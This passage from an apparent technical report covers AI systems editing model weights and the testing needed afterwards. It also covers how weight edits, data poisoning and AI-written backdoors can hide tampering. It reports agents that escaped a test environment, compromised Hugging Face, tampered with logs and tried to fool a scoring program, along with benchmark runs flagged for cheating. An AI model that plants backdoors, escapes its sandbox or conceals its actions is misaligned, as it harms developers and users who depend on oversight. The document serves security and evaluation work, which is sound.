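The MIT researchers reply that they tested a reasonable setting in which the model loops, and that turning thinking off does not fix the weights. This is a fair defense of the edit as a repair, since thinking mode had a real fault and Astra removed most of it. It is weaker as an argument that the edit improves the model, because users could get about the same score by leaving thinking off. Maier points out that the study did not compare the edit with simpler ways to stop loops, such as changing how the model picks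 its next token.

### Could a skilled person have done it?

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, thinks that in fixing the loops Astra did "exactly what a competent human researcher could have and would have done" (*LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, 2026). He says a person might write some texts that loop and some that do not, compare the model's internal vectors on them, find the weights that contribute most to the difference, and reduce them.

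Wang and colleagues at the University of California San Diego reach a similar conclusion by analysing the edit itself. They show that it is equivalent to a form of activation steering, which shifts a model's internal vectors along a chosen direction while the model runs. In this form, the size of the shift depends linearly on the vectors.

The researcher Nathan Barry later found a comparable edit with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. The edit changed about 16,290 weights. In Barry's tests, it scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit. But it reused the layers and direction Astra had chosen. With a direction Barry chose, the score was 47.8%.

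The method was already known, as critics say, but Astra still had to find the fault and choose good data. Wang and colleagues found that Astra's short invented texts gave a much better direction than real answers from Qwen would have. *Edits Without Abilities* reports that other frontier models have since reproduced the loop fix.

Whether Astra is better than a skilled researcher also matters less for oversight than for the debate about AI progress. A company that once had a few people able to make such an edit may now have hundreds of employees who could ask an AI system for one. Honnibal criticizes how the MIT researchers presented their work, but he thinks models from a year or two earlier would have failed at all the study's tasks.

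### Repairing and writing small networks

Takehi and colleagues ran several other experiments on much smaller networks. In one, a trained network with 172,000 weights controlled a simulated car that had to back up before jumping over a ramp. The network had failed all 256 attempts. The researchers gave Astra the weights and a recording of one failure, but no tools. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in a single reply, and the network then succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts. Maier considers the measurement solid but notes that it covers only one task and one edit.

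Astra also wrote whole networks for simplified arcade games, starting from all-zero weights. It had no tools and could not test the networks. The researchers compared its networks with ones they had trained for 500 million steps using PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that uses gradient training to increase a reward.

A team at the UK's Alan Turing Institute began repeating the study the day after it appeared. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) gives results for all three games.

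| Game | Astra's network, MIT study | Astra's networks, replication | Trained network, MIT study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517 | 514, 550 and 307 | 25 |
| Asterix | 53 | 66 on average | 55 |
| Seaquest | 53 | 26 on average | 89 |

The trained networks were probably a weak baseline. Goworek and colleagues cite an earlier paper in which a better-tuned PPO network scored 679 on Breakout, though the scoring may have been different. But Astra had not simply memorized a network. When the team asked it for networks to play mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout, which exist nowhere else, its networks averaged 515. Its network for the normal game scored almost nothing on either version.

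Astra writes such a network by designing rules and translating them into weights. Its Breakout network in the MIT study uses only 815 of the 20,486 available weights. Two units compute the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to separately translate the network back into ordinary code without running it. Both resulting programs produced the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the team tested. A reviewer could therefore check a network like this far more thoroughly than a trained one.

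The approach works less well when nobody can state the rules. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognizes handwritten digits, without access to any images. Over three runs, its networks averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82.0%, and a trained network of the same design gets 96.7%.

Being able to run the network also makes a large difference. In the MIT study, Astra wrote networks that play Go on a small board. Against a trained network of the same size, Astra's networks won 26 to 43% of games when it could not run anything and 70 to 79% when it could run 50 forward passes.

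### Reading weights

An AI system that understood weights well could plan an edit without running the model, and could perhaps check other people's edits. The MIT study has weaker evidence for this ability than for editing. Astra named the right game for four trained networks and the right shape for three networks that draw shapes. Goedecke showed that the games are easy to identify, because the inputs correspond to labelled squares on a grid. Three lines of code produce a map of the squares each network responds to, and a paddle or a maze is immediately visible.

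Goworek and colleagues repeated the game test, and Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each got 12 out of 12. When the team shuffled the weights, both models did no better than chance, so they had been getting their answers from the weights. On networks for three less familiar games, Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked. In a game where the player hits moles, for example, it did not identify which action was the hit.

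Results on language models were mixed. Astra named the training language of three small models in all six attempts, though its stated confidence was only 0.48 to 0.62 with three languages to choose from. It also identified every attention component that copies earlier text in those models. It failed in all four attempts to pick out a version of Gemma that flattered its users using the weights alone. After the researchers let it see attention patterns, which show how the model moves information between tokens, it was right three times out of three, a result that guessing would achieve one time in eight.

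Honnibal objects that the MIT post's opening summary makes these experiments look like one technique. Astra read raw numbers without tools only for networks with at most 172,000 weights. It used Python for every language model, and it could also run Qwen.

The Turing Institute team also tested whether AI systems could find a sabotaged language model by reading its weights as text. Astra picked the sabotaged model out of a pair in 10 of 10 attempts when the sabotage was part of training from the start, but only 7 of 10 when it came from a little extra training at the end. It never identified the trigger. Both models in each pair came from gradient training, so these figures do not directly measure how well Astra would detect a weight edit.

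A few successes can give a misleading picture of a model's reliability. Willison's laptop copy of Qwen 3.8 27B named three of the four games correctly, taking about an hour for each. When Goworek and colleagues gave the same model 132 attempts, it was right in 50 (38%). That is far from reliable, though better than its result on shuffled weights, where it was right in 17 of 116 attempts (15%).

### How reliable are AI editors?

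Several groups have since tested AI editors on many more cases. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave Astra 1,461 problems on small networks. Astra could write analysis programs and run a network up to 50 times, but it could not train anything or fit weights to a network's outputs. It solved 83% of the problems. The researchers excluded another 149 failures because nobody had shown that those problems were solvable under the rules. Including them would lower the pass rate to 76%.

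Astra solved all 448 problems in which the weights alone determined the answer, but only 514 of the 742 in which success depended on how a network behaved on real data that Astra had not seen. Repairs in this second group were especially hard, and Astra completed only 25 of 79. The researchers found that in the failures, Astra had relied on false assumptions without checking them. For example, it treated a nonlinear network as linear, or judged how large a repair should be without measuring it.

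A company repairing a real model would usually face the harder kind of problem, because it cares how the model will behave on questions users have not asked yet. But AI systems are improving. On 30 instances from the tasks Astra found hardest, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did much better.

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested other models on 42 tasks, with networks that ranged from 2,000 weights to 7 billion. Their score for a task runs from 0 to 1:

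S = G · e^(−2.23D) · (1 − 0.1u) · (1 − 0.1c)

G is the share of the possible improvement that the AI system achieved. D is the drop in performance on other tests, and u and c are the shares of the weight-change and compute budgets that the system used. An edit that achieves 80% of the possible improvement, causes a 10% drop on other tests and uses half of each budget scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.58.

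The table gives the average scores of the two strongest models. Marasini and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra.

| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repairing a network | 0.404 | 0.571 |
| Recognizing impossible edits | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Writing a network from scratch | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

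GPT-6.1-sol's repair score leaves out four tasks about reasoning loops, which the team did not run because they took too much computing time. Opus 5.5 scored above zero on three of the four. No AI system repaired language models nearly as well as gradient methods can.

The scores are somewhat too low, because the benchmark gives zero to any run that its monitoring software flags for possible cheating, such as secret gradient training, until a person reviews it. Nobody had yet reviewed the 11 flagged runs of Opus 5.5 or the 7 of GPT-6.1-sol. The monitoring seems to work well. The team tried 29 scripted ways of cheating, three times each. The software flagged 28 of them every time, and the sandbox blocked the other one. The software raised no false alarms in 90 honest runs.

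In the tasks that test recognizing impossible edits, the AI system has to decide whether a model has an ability that some fault is blocking, as Qwen did, or lacks the ability altogether. If the ability is missing, it should decline to edit. The Claude models did about as well as random guessing, so an engineer who asks an AI system for an improvement that no edit can deliver may get an edit anyway.

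AI editors do better when the task is narrow and they have examples. Skianis and Likas compared editing with fine-tuning, giving the editors 16 examples of a simple task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and letting them run the small model 50 times. With their finished edits, the model was right about 88 to 93% of the time. A script the researchers wrote to apply the editors' usual method did almost as well on opposites and capital cities but scored 38% on translation and close to zero on arithmetic, where the AI editors adapted their approach.

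Claude Opus 5.5's finished edits averaged 90.4%, but its average fell to 80.5% counting unfinished runs. When the researchers rephrased the tasks as questions and answers, accuracy after Claude Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13%, compared with 48% after a small fine-tuning update and 89% for the original model with the examples in its prompt. An editor told it would be tested on four wordings averaged 78%, compared with 32% otherwise, but lost some accuracy on the original wording.

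In another version of the experiment, Gemini 4 Argon got a one-sentence description of the task and 16 inputs without answers, and it supplied the answers from its own knowledge. It finished 14 of 18 runs, and those edits were right 94% of the time on new inputs. If anyone had saved the data behind such an edit, a company that asked for it would find examples that an AI system had made up during the session.

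### From experiments to regular use

Takehi and colleagues predict that AI systems will soon routinely optimize neural network weights. Researchers have already tried the approach on other kinds of networks, including some for medical imaging and one for guiding a tractor (*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*).

Goedecke expects ordinary training to remain the best way to change a model, much as programmers still write source code rather than edit the compiled program. Goworek and colleagues add that paying a frontier model to write a small network may cost more than training one. These are good reasons to doubt that AI editors will replace large training runs, but they apply less to a quick repair of a finished model, where the alternative is to collect data and set up a new training run. Franzen describes an AI assistant that diagnoses a network's fault and proposes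 a patch, but presents this as a possible way of working, not yet an established commercial capability.

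## What can a well-meant edit break?

An engineer who corrects a fact in a model will usually check the edit by asking the model about that fact. Researchers long evaluated editing methods in much the same way, and the methods scored about 96%. The same methods do much worse on the harder tests from 2025 and 2026.

### Does the new answer hold up?

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, traced the high scores to how researchers ran the tests. The usual test supplied each correct token before the model predicted the next one. If the right answer was "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that would have started with the wrong name was still given "Wilhelm Conrad" and only had to add "Röntgen". The test also cut the output off at the length of the right answer, which hid anything the model went on to write.

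The team collected 19,249 questions from three standard question sets and edited models to correct their wrong answers. In the realistic test, the edited models answered in their own words until they stopped, and another language model judged the answers.

| Model | Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits in a row, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% |
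| Llama 2, 7B | MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% |
| Mistral, 7B | ROME | 84.5% | 55.5% | 0.1% |
| Mistral, 7B | MEMIT | 85.0% | 56.3% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3, 8B | ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3, 8B | MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% |

The paper's headline figure for single edits is lower, at 38.5%, which is an average across six methods on Llama 2. Two of those methods keep new facts in a separate memory and scored 1% and 22%.

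In one comparison on Llama 3, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the software stopped cutting the model's answers short. After giving the answer, edited models repeated it over and over or added something false. One gave the right date for April Fools' Day and then wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

An edited model may also give the new answer where it makes no sense. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, made 2,000 edits with each of nine methods and then tested the edited models on negated versions of the questions. For example, one edit changed the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, and the negated question was "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". After MEMIT edits to one set of facts, Llama 3 gave the new answer 98.2% of the time to the normal questions and 69.4% of the time to the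 negated ones. The paper presents this as a failure on all four of its datasets, but on one of them the rate for negated questions was only 6.2%. A model that ignores the word "not" would fail this test however good the edit was, so the unedited model should be tested too.

The paper's true-or-false results are harder to dismiss. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5 gave the new answer in 93.4% of cases but judged the matching statement correctly in only 37.3%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

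### Facts close to the edited one

Changing one fact should change some others. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses the example of an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The model should then name the same person when asked for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince founded the label. Its answer about Prince's mother should not change.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested edits to GPT-J on groups of facts, some of which should change with the edit and some of which should not. Averaged over five methods, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so. Of the facts that should have stayed the same, 64.7% were right before the edit and wrong after it. These are the facts most exposed to an edit, so the rate of such errors across all the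 model's facts is presumably much lower.

AlphaEdit did the most damage, breaking 71.2% of the facts that should have stayed the same, even though its formula barely changes the outputs for its sampled inputs. This is probably because a question about Prince's mother produces nearly the same key at the edited matrix as a question about his sibling, so it also gets the changed output. Huang and colleagues also found more damage where the model's internal vectors for the facts to be kept were close together, though this is only a correlation.

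One editing method plans the changes to a whole group of facts together and rejects an edit if the planned vectors do not lead to the right answers. On Llama 3, it rejected about 4% of requests. On the harder of two tests of whether edits leave other facts unchanged, it scored 63.8%, compared with 49.7% for the best earlier method, but it still failed more than a third of that test.

An edit can damage a model's knowledge of facts that have no obvious connection to it. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) scores pairs of facts by how similar the model's internal vectors for them are, which takes one partial run of the model per fact. A company could use these scores to find test questions that nobody would think of from the edit's subject alone.

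### General ability and repeated edits

A single edit can occasionally ruin a model. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. ROME edits raised it from 17.8 to 44.5 on average in GPT-2 XL, and to more than a million in extreme cases. In the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, it rose only from 7.4 to 8.1.

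Collapse after many edits is much more common. The last column of the table above shows ROME and MEMIT failing almost completely after 1,000 edits in a row. Yang and colleagues also followed 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, made in five batches of 20. Each new batch damaged the earlier edits, and the later batches worked less well even when first applied.

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the collapse to growth in the edited matrix. Repeated MEMIT edits take no account of earlier ones, so in the worst case the matrix grows in proportion to the number of edits, t. Methods that protect the keys of earlier edits, such as AlphaEdit, keep the growth below a constant times 1 + log t. The team's own method keeps it below the constant alone, which is about ten times lower after 10,000 edits, when 1 + log t is about 10. The proof assumes that the keys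 and the gaps between current and wanted outputs stay below a fixed size, an assumption that may fail when a model is close to collapse.

The new method makes edits one at a time but produces the same matrix as a single batch edit of all the facts so far. It keeps a running total of the product kkᵀ for each key k and takes every key and target from the original model, so the company has to keep the parent checkpoint. The match is exact only if the edits to different layers do not depend on each other, but in standard MEMIT they do.

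In the team's tests on Llama 3, ordinary MEMIT and AlphaEdit had both failed after 2,000 single edits. The new version of MEMIT kept working through all 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights.

| Measure | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the new answer | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Gives it when the question is reworded | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Keeps its original answer to unrelated questions | 11.3% | 8.8% |
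| MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test | 72.5% | 70.5% |

The MMLU score hardly changed, but the model kept few of its original answers to questions unrelated to the edits. The share it kept was already so low after 1,000 edits that either the early edits did most of the damage or the test of those answers is very strict. In both cases, a company that ran only MMLU would have missed the changed answers.

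Other recent methods also let a model take more edits before it fails. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the methods that withstand many edits share a step that rescales updates using running statistics, and that removing this step makes the model collapse immediately. *HiEdit* (2026) gives examples of Llama 3 answering correctly after 20,000 edits, where older methods had produced broken output or lost earlier edits. The number of edits a model can take therefore depends on the method, and a company has to retest old edits along with each new one.

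### The old answer may still be there

An edit that replaces an answer may still leave the old one in place, because unedited layers may also help the model recall the fact.

Holmov and colleagues tested this with a mask, which sets selected weights in an edited matrix to zero. They trained a mask on one group of edited facts, then applied it to a second group. Zeroing between 4.5% and 15.3% of the matrix's weights made the models prefer the original answer again for 68 to 82% of the second group, compared with at most 7% without the mask. The mask could not have supplied the old answers itself, because it can only set weights to zero and was trained on different facts.

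The team thinks the edited matrix produces an unusually strong signal, which the attention blocks in later layers pick up instead of the original fact. The later feed-forward blocks work much as before. When the researchers kept the mask on during new ROME edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) recovered the answers that models gave before editing, without changing any weights. Their method, MEMENTO, puts 16 learned vectors in front of every question. They trained the vectors on 1,000 edited facts and tested them on 1,000 others, using three models and five editing methods. With the vectors, the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's for 80.07% of the test facts. With a version made of ordinary text, which a user could type into a chat window, the predictions matched for 49.0%. The vectors worked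 about as well on CoME, an editing method based on unlearning the old fact, as on the other methods.

The vectors also raised the share of facts that unedited models recalled, from 35.8% to 55.1% on average, so part of the effect may be a general improvement in recall rather than a reversal of the edit. Baser and colleagues do not claim to have found an intact copy of the old fact inside the model, but for someone who wanted the fact removed, it matters more that the model can still produce it.

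Information that an edit was meant to delete may still be recoverable, which is a serious problem because Youssef and colleagues list removing sensitive data among the legitimate uses of editing. Suppose a company edits a model so that it stops giving out a person's home address, or instructions for making something dangerous. If the company publishes the weights, anyone with the skill can try to recover the information with a mask or learned vectors. If the unedited parent model is public, they can look for the information there instead. Keeping the weights private makes recovery much harder, but if someone with access finds a text prompt that brings the information back, that prompt could work for anyone who obtains it.

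Both studies tested public facts, such as people's occupations and languages, which a model may have seen many times in training. An address that appeared once may be stored differently, so the recovery rates might not apply to it. A company should try to recover the actual information before calling it deleted, though a failed attempt would not prove that it was gone. Baser and colleagues consider retraining from scratch the strongest guarantee but too expensive in practice. For most companies, an edit can therefore only supplement output filters and limits on access.

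### Refusals and other safety behavior

General tests can also miss changes in safety. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) compares edited versions of LLaMA 2 on hazardous technical questions. The version that gave harmful answers most often scored 44.73% on MMLU, the one that gave them least often scored 44.88%, and the unedited model scored 45.15%. These scores are so close that they are almost no help in identifying the more dangerous version.

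Merging can dilute safety training. A chat model starts as a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and further training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some of them. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging two chat models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with their own base models in different proportions. As the base model's share rose, scores on a test of toxic output worsened until they settled around the base models' level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge changed little, staying between 60 and 62% for Qwen.

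The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. A company that keeps its base model private could not rely on this argument. Averaging the weights does not guarantee this level of safety either, because a merged network can behave unlike both of the networks it combines, as in the earlier x − y example. Song and Zheng recommend adversarial testing of the merged model itself and checking whether its safety varies with its level of ability.

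Quantization can have a similar effect. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), Qwen3-4B complied with 35.92% of 426 harmful requests at 16 bits and 44.13% at 4 bits, a difference of 35 requests. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantization usually weakens safety but can also make a model refuse more, so tests need to include harmless requests too.

Companies often quantize a model as one of the last steps before release. Safety tests on the original 16-bit model would then cover a version that users never run.

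### Which tests to rerun

These results suggest five sets of tests after an edit, and a sixth if the edit was meant to remove information.

| Evaluation | What to test |
|---|---|
| Intended effect | The new fact or skill in several wordings, with full-length answers, including negated and true-or-false questions |
| Neighboring cases | Facts that should change with the edit, other facts about the same subject, facts with similar internal vectors, and all earlier edits |
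| General ability | Broad benchmarks, perplexity on ordinary text, and unrelated questions the parent answered correctly |
| Refusals and other safety behavior | Harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and toxic or biased output |
| Recovery, for edits meant to remove information | Attempts to bring back the old answer through prompts and, if the company will publish the weights, through changes to them |
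| The exact file for deployment | All of the above, after the last merge, quantization or other conversion |

The edit's intended effect should also be tested in the final round, because quantization can undo an edit. At 4 bits, a slightly changed weight may round to the same value as the parent model's weight.

Evaluators should run the same tests on the edited model and its parent, with the same settings, in every mode that users can choose. The repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, for example, improved results in thinking mode but slightly worsened them in the default mode. Comparing the two models question by question is better than comparing averages, because 20 new failures and 20 new successes would leave the average unchanged.

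Small tests can miss small changes. On 426 requests, a compliance rate near 40% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, and reducing it to half a point would take about 9,600 requests. Running the full set after every trial edit would be slow, so a company could use short tests during development and keep the full set for the release file.

At least some of the test data should be new to whoever made the edit. In experiments by Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's failures came on problems that depended on real data it had not seen.

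## How could a weight edit hide tampering or a backdoor?

The tests in the previous section look for unintended damage. An attacker can choose a change that these tests are unlikely to catch, such as one that adds a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present.

### Who could tamper with the weights

Editing a model's weights requires write access, the ability to change or replace the file that holds them. Chatting with the model does not provide it. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) name four kinds of attacker who might tamper with a model: states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organizations. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely, and they leave out ordinary criminals, who can earn more from ransomware or from stealing the model.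 For weight edits, attackers differ mainly in how they get write access.

Employees who train, merge or quantize models already write to checkpoints as part of their job, so a dishonest insider mainly needs a time when nobody checks the result. Banerjee and Aarne worry about junior engineers, who work directly on the weights without attracting much attention, and about executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need.

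An intruder has to steal an employee's login or exploit a flaw in the company's software, then find the checkpoint the company plans to release and change it without breaking it. States have the money and staff for this, and they can also recruit an insider.

An attacker can tamper with a company's model without access to its systems. Many companies build on checkpoints that somebody else published, and whoever controls the published file can edit it before the download. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a malicious maintainer, a hijacked publishing account and interception between the download site and the user as possible routes. Merging models adds to the risk, because one merge can combine checkpoints from several unknown publishers.

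A misaligned AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own and pursues goals its developers did not intend. It could get write access to a model from an engineer who asks it to repair the model, or it might break in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the company's agents used an unknown flaw in a package-storage program to escape their test environment in July 2026 and then compromised Hugging Face. They also targeted OpenAI's own infrastructure. The evaluator METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated, and Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents tried to tamper with logs.

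Banerjee and Aarne thought current models probably lacked the ability to attack another model's integrity. The July incident weakens that view, since agents can evidently gain access they were not given, and the experiments with GPT-6 Astra show that AI systems can edit weights. But the agents in July were trying to trick a scoring program into accepting their cheats, so the incident is not evidence that an AI agent would try to build its own goals into another model.

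### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which aims to make a model worse (for example, less capable or more expensive to run), from subversion, which aims to add behavior that serves the attacker.

Sabotage is usually easier to notice, because it lowers benchmark scores. But in a separate essay, Banerjee points out that an attack could make a model worse at real work without lowering its benchmark scores, and that even a visible drop may be hard to trace to its cause. The essay's example is Stuxnet, a computer program that destroyed Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings.

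Subversion that gives a model a general political bias is fairly easy to find, because the bias will show up when evaluators ask many political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne are most concerned about secret loyalties, where a model works toward someone's interests across many situations without needing a trigger.

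*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a model could be secretly loyal to a hostile state or to an executive at an AI company. According to the paper, researchers can already train simple versions of these loyalties into open models, and auditors who can only question the model do not find them. Such a loyalty would probably be harder to produce by editing weights than by training, because the edits that work best so far change one fact or one narrow behavior, while a loyalty has to influence many kinds of decisions.

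### PoisonGPT

In the best-known public demonstration of tampering by weight edit, *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin planted a false fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They worked for Mithril Security, which was developing a tool to prove where models come from and so had a commercial reason to stress the danger.

Two researchers used one ROME edit to make a model answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the moon. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the real name, so the trick depended on users overlooking the missing letter. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a notice that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not mention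 the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the page after the researchers announced that the model was malicious.

Huynh and Hardouin also ran the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found a difference of only 0.1% in accuracy. They concluded that evaluation can hardly detect such an edit. Their result shows this only for ToxiGen, which doesn't test facts about astronauts. A short quiz on space history would have exposed the edit, because the model gave the false answer to anyone who asked.

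Their claim that the model's other facts stayed the same is also doubtful. They report no test of related facts, and in tests by Huang and colleagues, edits to GPT-J often broke such facts. The demonstration is better evidence that anyone could publish an altered copy of a well-known model under a similar name, and that a benchmark chosen without knowledge of the edit would not reveal the change.

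### Backdoors written by AI systems

The makers of PoisonGPT had to know about ROME and run its code. Three years later, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) found in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* that AI systems could plant backdoors by editing weights directly when asked in plain language. The edited models mostly kept their accuracy on ordinary inputs.

The three networks in this study were small. The only language model had about 500 million weights, and the researchers tested it on sorting news articles into four categories. Only one of the five AI editors succeeded on all three networks. The researchers did not have complete records of the attempts, so they could not estimate how often a new request would succeed.

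Such an attack costs little. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) report spending less than $30 on AI usage for each model they edited, though they also needed a powerful graphics card. The experiments in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* ran partly on consumer hardware, with rented computers for larger models.

Not every published attack works on current models. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an older closed-form editing attack on three newer open models, with two tasks each. Its best success rate was 40%, and in three of the six cases it was zero or close to it. The attack had worked almost perfectly on GPT-2, so results from old models can overstate the danger to new ones.

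### Why a good average score cannot rule out a backdoor

In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the news-sorting model correctly sorted 94.79% of 7,600 ordinary articles before the edit and 94.50% after it, a difference of 22 more mistakes. The standard error of such a score is about a quarter of a percentage point, so testing on a different sample of articles could easily change it by that much. The backdoor itself did not affect the score, because the ordinary articles did not contain the trigger.

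Suppose that a share p of all inputs contains the trigger, and that evaluators draw n test inputs at random. The chance that a single input lacks the trigger is 1 − p, so the chance that at least one of the n inputs contains it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of inputs with the trigger | Chance that 7,600 random tests include it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.95% | About 3,000 |
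| 1 in 10,000 | 53% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.8% | About 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0008% | About 3 billion |

Even a test that includes the trigger may not reveal the backdoor. If the backdoor makes one answer in 7,600 wrong, the average score falls by about 0.013 percentage points. The trigger would have to appear in at least 1% of the questions to lower the score by a full point. In practice, an evaluator would have to read the individual wrong answer and recognize that it was not an ordinary mistake.

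The calculation also assumes that test questions resemble the inputs a model receives in use. A trigger known only to the attacker may not appear in any benchmark. In that case p is zero for the test, and running more questions of the same kind will never find the trigger.

A backdoor that responds only to an obscure phrase is easier to hide than one that responds to common inputs, but it affects fewer users, as Banerjee's essay explains. One that responds to common inputs could do a lot of harm, but somebody would probably notice it before release. This trade-off gives less protection when attackers can supply the trigger themselves. In one case that Dabholkar and colleagues consider, a company uses a model to block harmful images and the attacker uploads the images, so the trigger can be as rare as the attacker likes.

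Benchmarks are still useful against sabotage and careless edits. To guard against backdoors, a company also has to examine the weights or establish who changed them. Examining the weights has proven limits too.

### Is data poisoning the bigger danger?

Banerjee and Aarne rank data poisoning (putting harmful examples into a model's training data) above direct changes to the weights. Much of the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes from the public web, so an attacker can contribute to it without access to the company. Poisoning the data for post-training, the later stages that turn the model into an assistant or agent, usually takes an insider, who can study the company's data filters and prepare examples that pass them.

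They give direct weight changes a lower priority because they consider them easy to detect. Their examples are setting weights to zero, which leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise, which raises the loss above the values logged during training. Both are crude, and a more targeted edit need not leave rows of zeros or noticeably raise the loss. The backdoored news model, for example, lost only 0.29 points of accuracy. Their argument therefore does not cover targeted edits, which matter most here. Banerjee also concedes that developers could have the data to detect tampering and not look at it, and would not be surprised if those in a hurry skipped the checks.

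Banerjee and Aarne do take one related attack seriously, the model swap, in which an attacker trains a harmful model and puts it in place of the real one. An attacker could get the same effect without training anything, by replacing the approved file with an edited checkpoint. On this reading, their report gives more reason for concern about weight edits than its ranking suggests.

Data poisoning is still a serious concern. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

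A complete training log might not reveal this. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, less than 1% of the 46.1 million tokens in a single step of Marin's training run. Spread across 390,000 steps, the documents would not visibly change the loss curve. A full list of the data would include them, but someone would have to find them among trillions of tokens.

The 250-document result may not hold for every backdoor or every model. The backdoor tested only made the models produce gibberish, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the result concerns simple backdoors with low-stakes behavior. In a smaller experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was far smaller than frontier models, and that the result does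 not prove an attacker could teach such a model to steal data.

A later study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), removes part of this doubt. It found that a backdoor from pretraining data could survive clean post-training and make the finished AI agent run an attacker's commands. The main experiments used far more poison, about 100 million tokens, and the largest model had 4 billion weights. After pretraining, the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%, so the averages didn't reveal the backdoor here either.

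Data poisoning has also affected a commercial product, xAI's Grok 4. Banerjee's essay describes how the model learned an accidental backdoor from posts by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who publishes prompts that get around models' safeguards. A complete log of the training run is therefore not enough reason for a company to trust a model.

Weight edits give an attacker different advantages.

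| | Poisoned public data | Poisoned post-training data | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | None inside the company | Usually an insider's access | Write access to a checkpoint, or control of one that the company will download |
| Who pays for the computing | The company, which trains on the data | The company | The attacker, but the cost can be small |
| Control over the result | Low; filters may remove the data | Higher; an insider can study the filters | High; the attacker can test the edited model first |
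| What the backdoor must survive | Filtering, all later training and the evaluations | The rest of post-training and the evaluations | Only the steps after the edit, possibly none |

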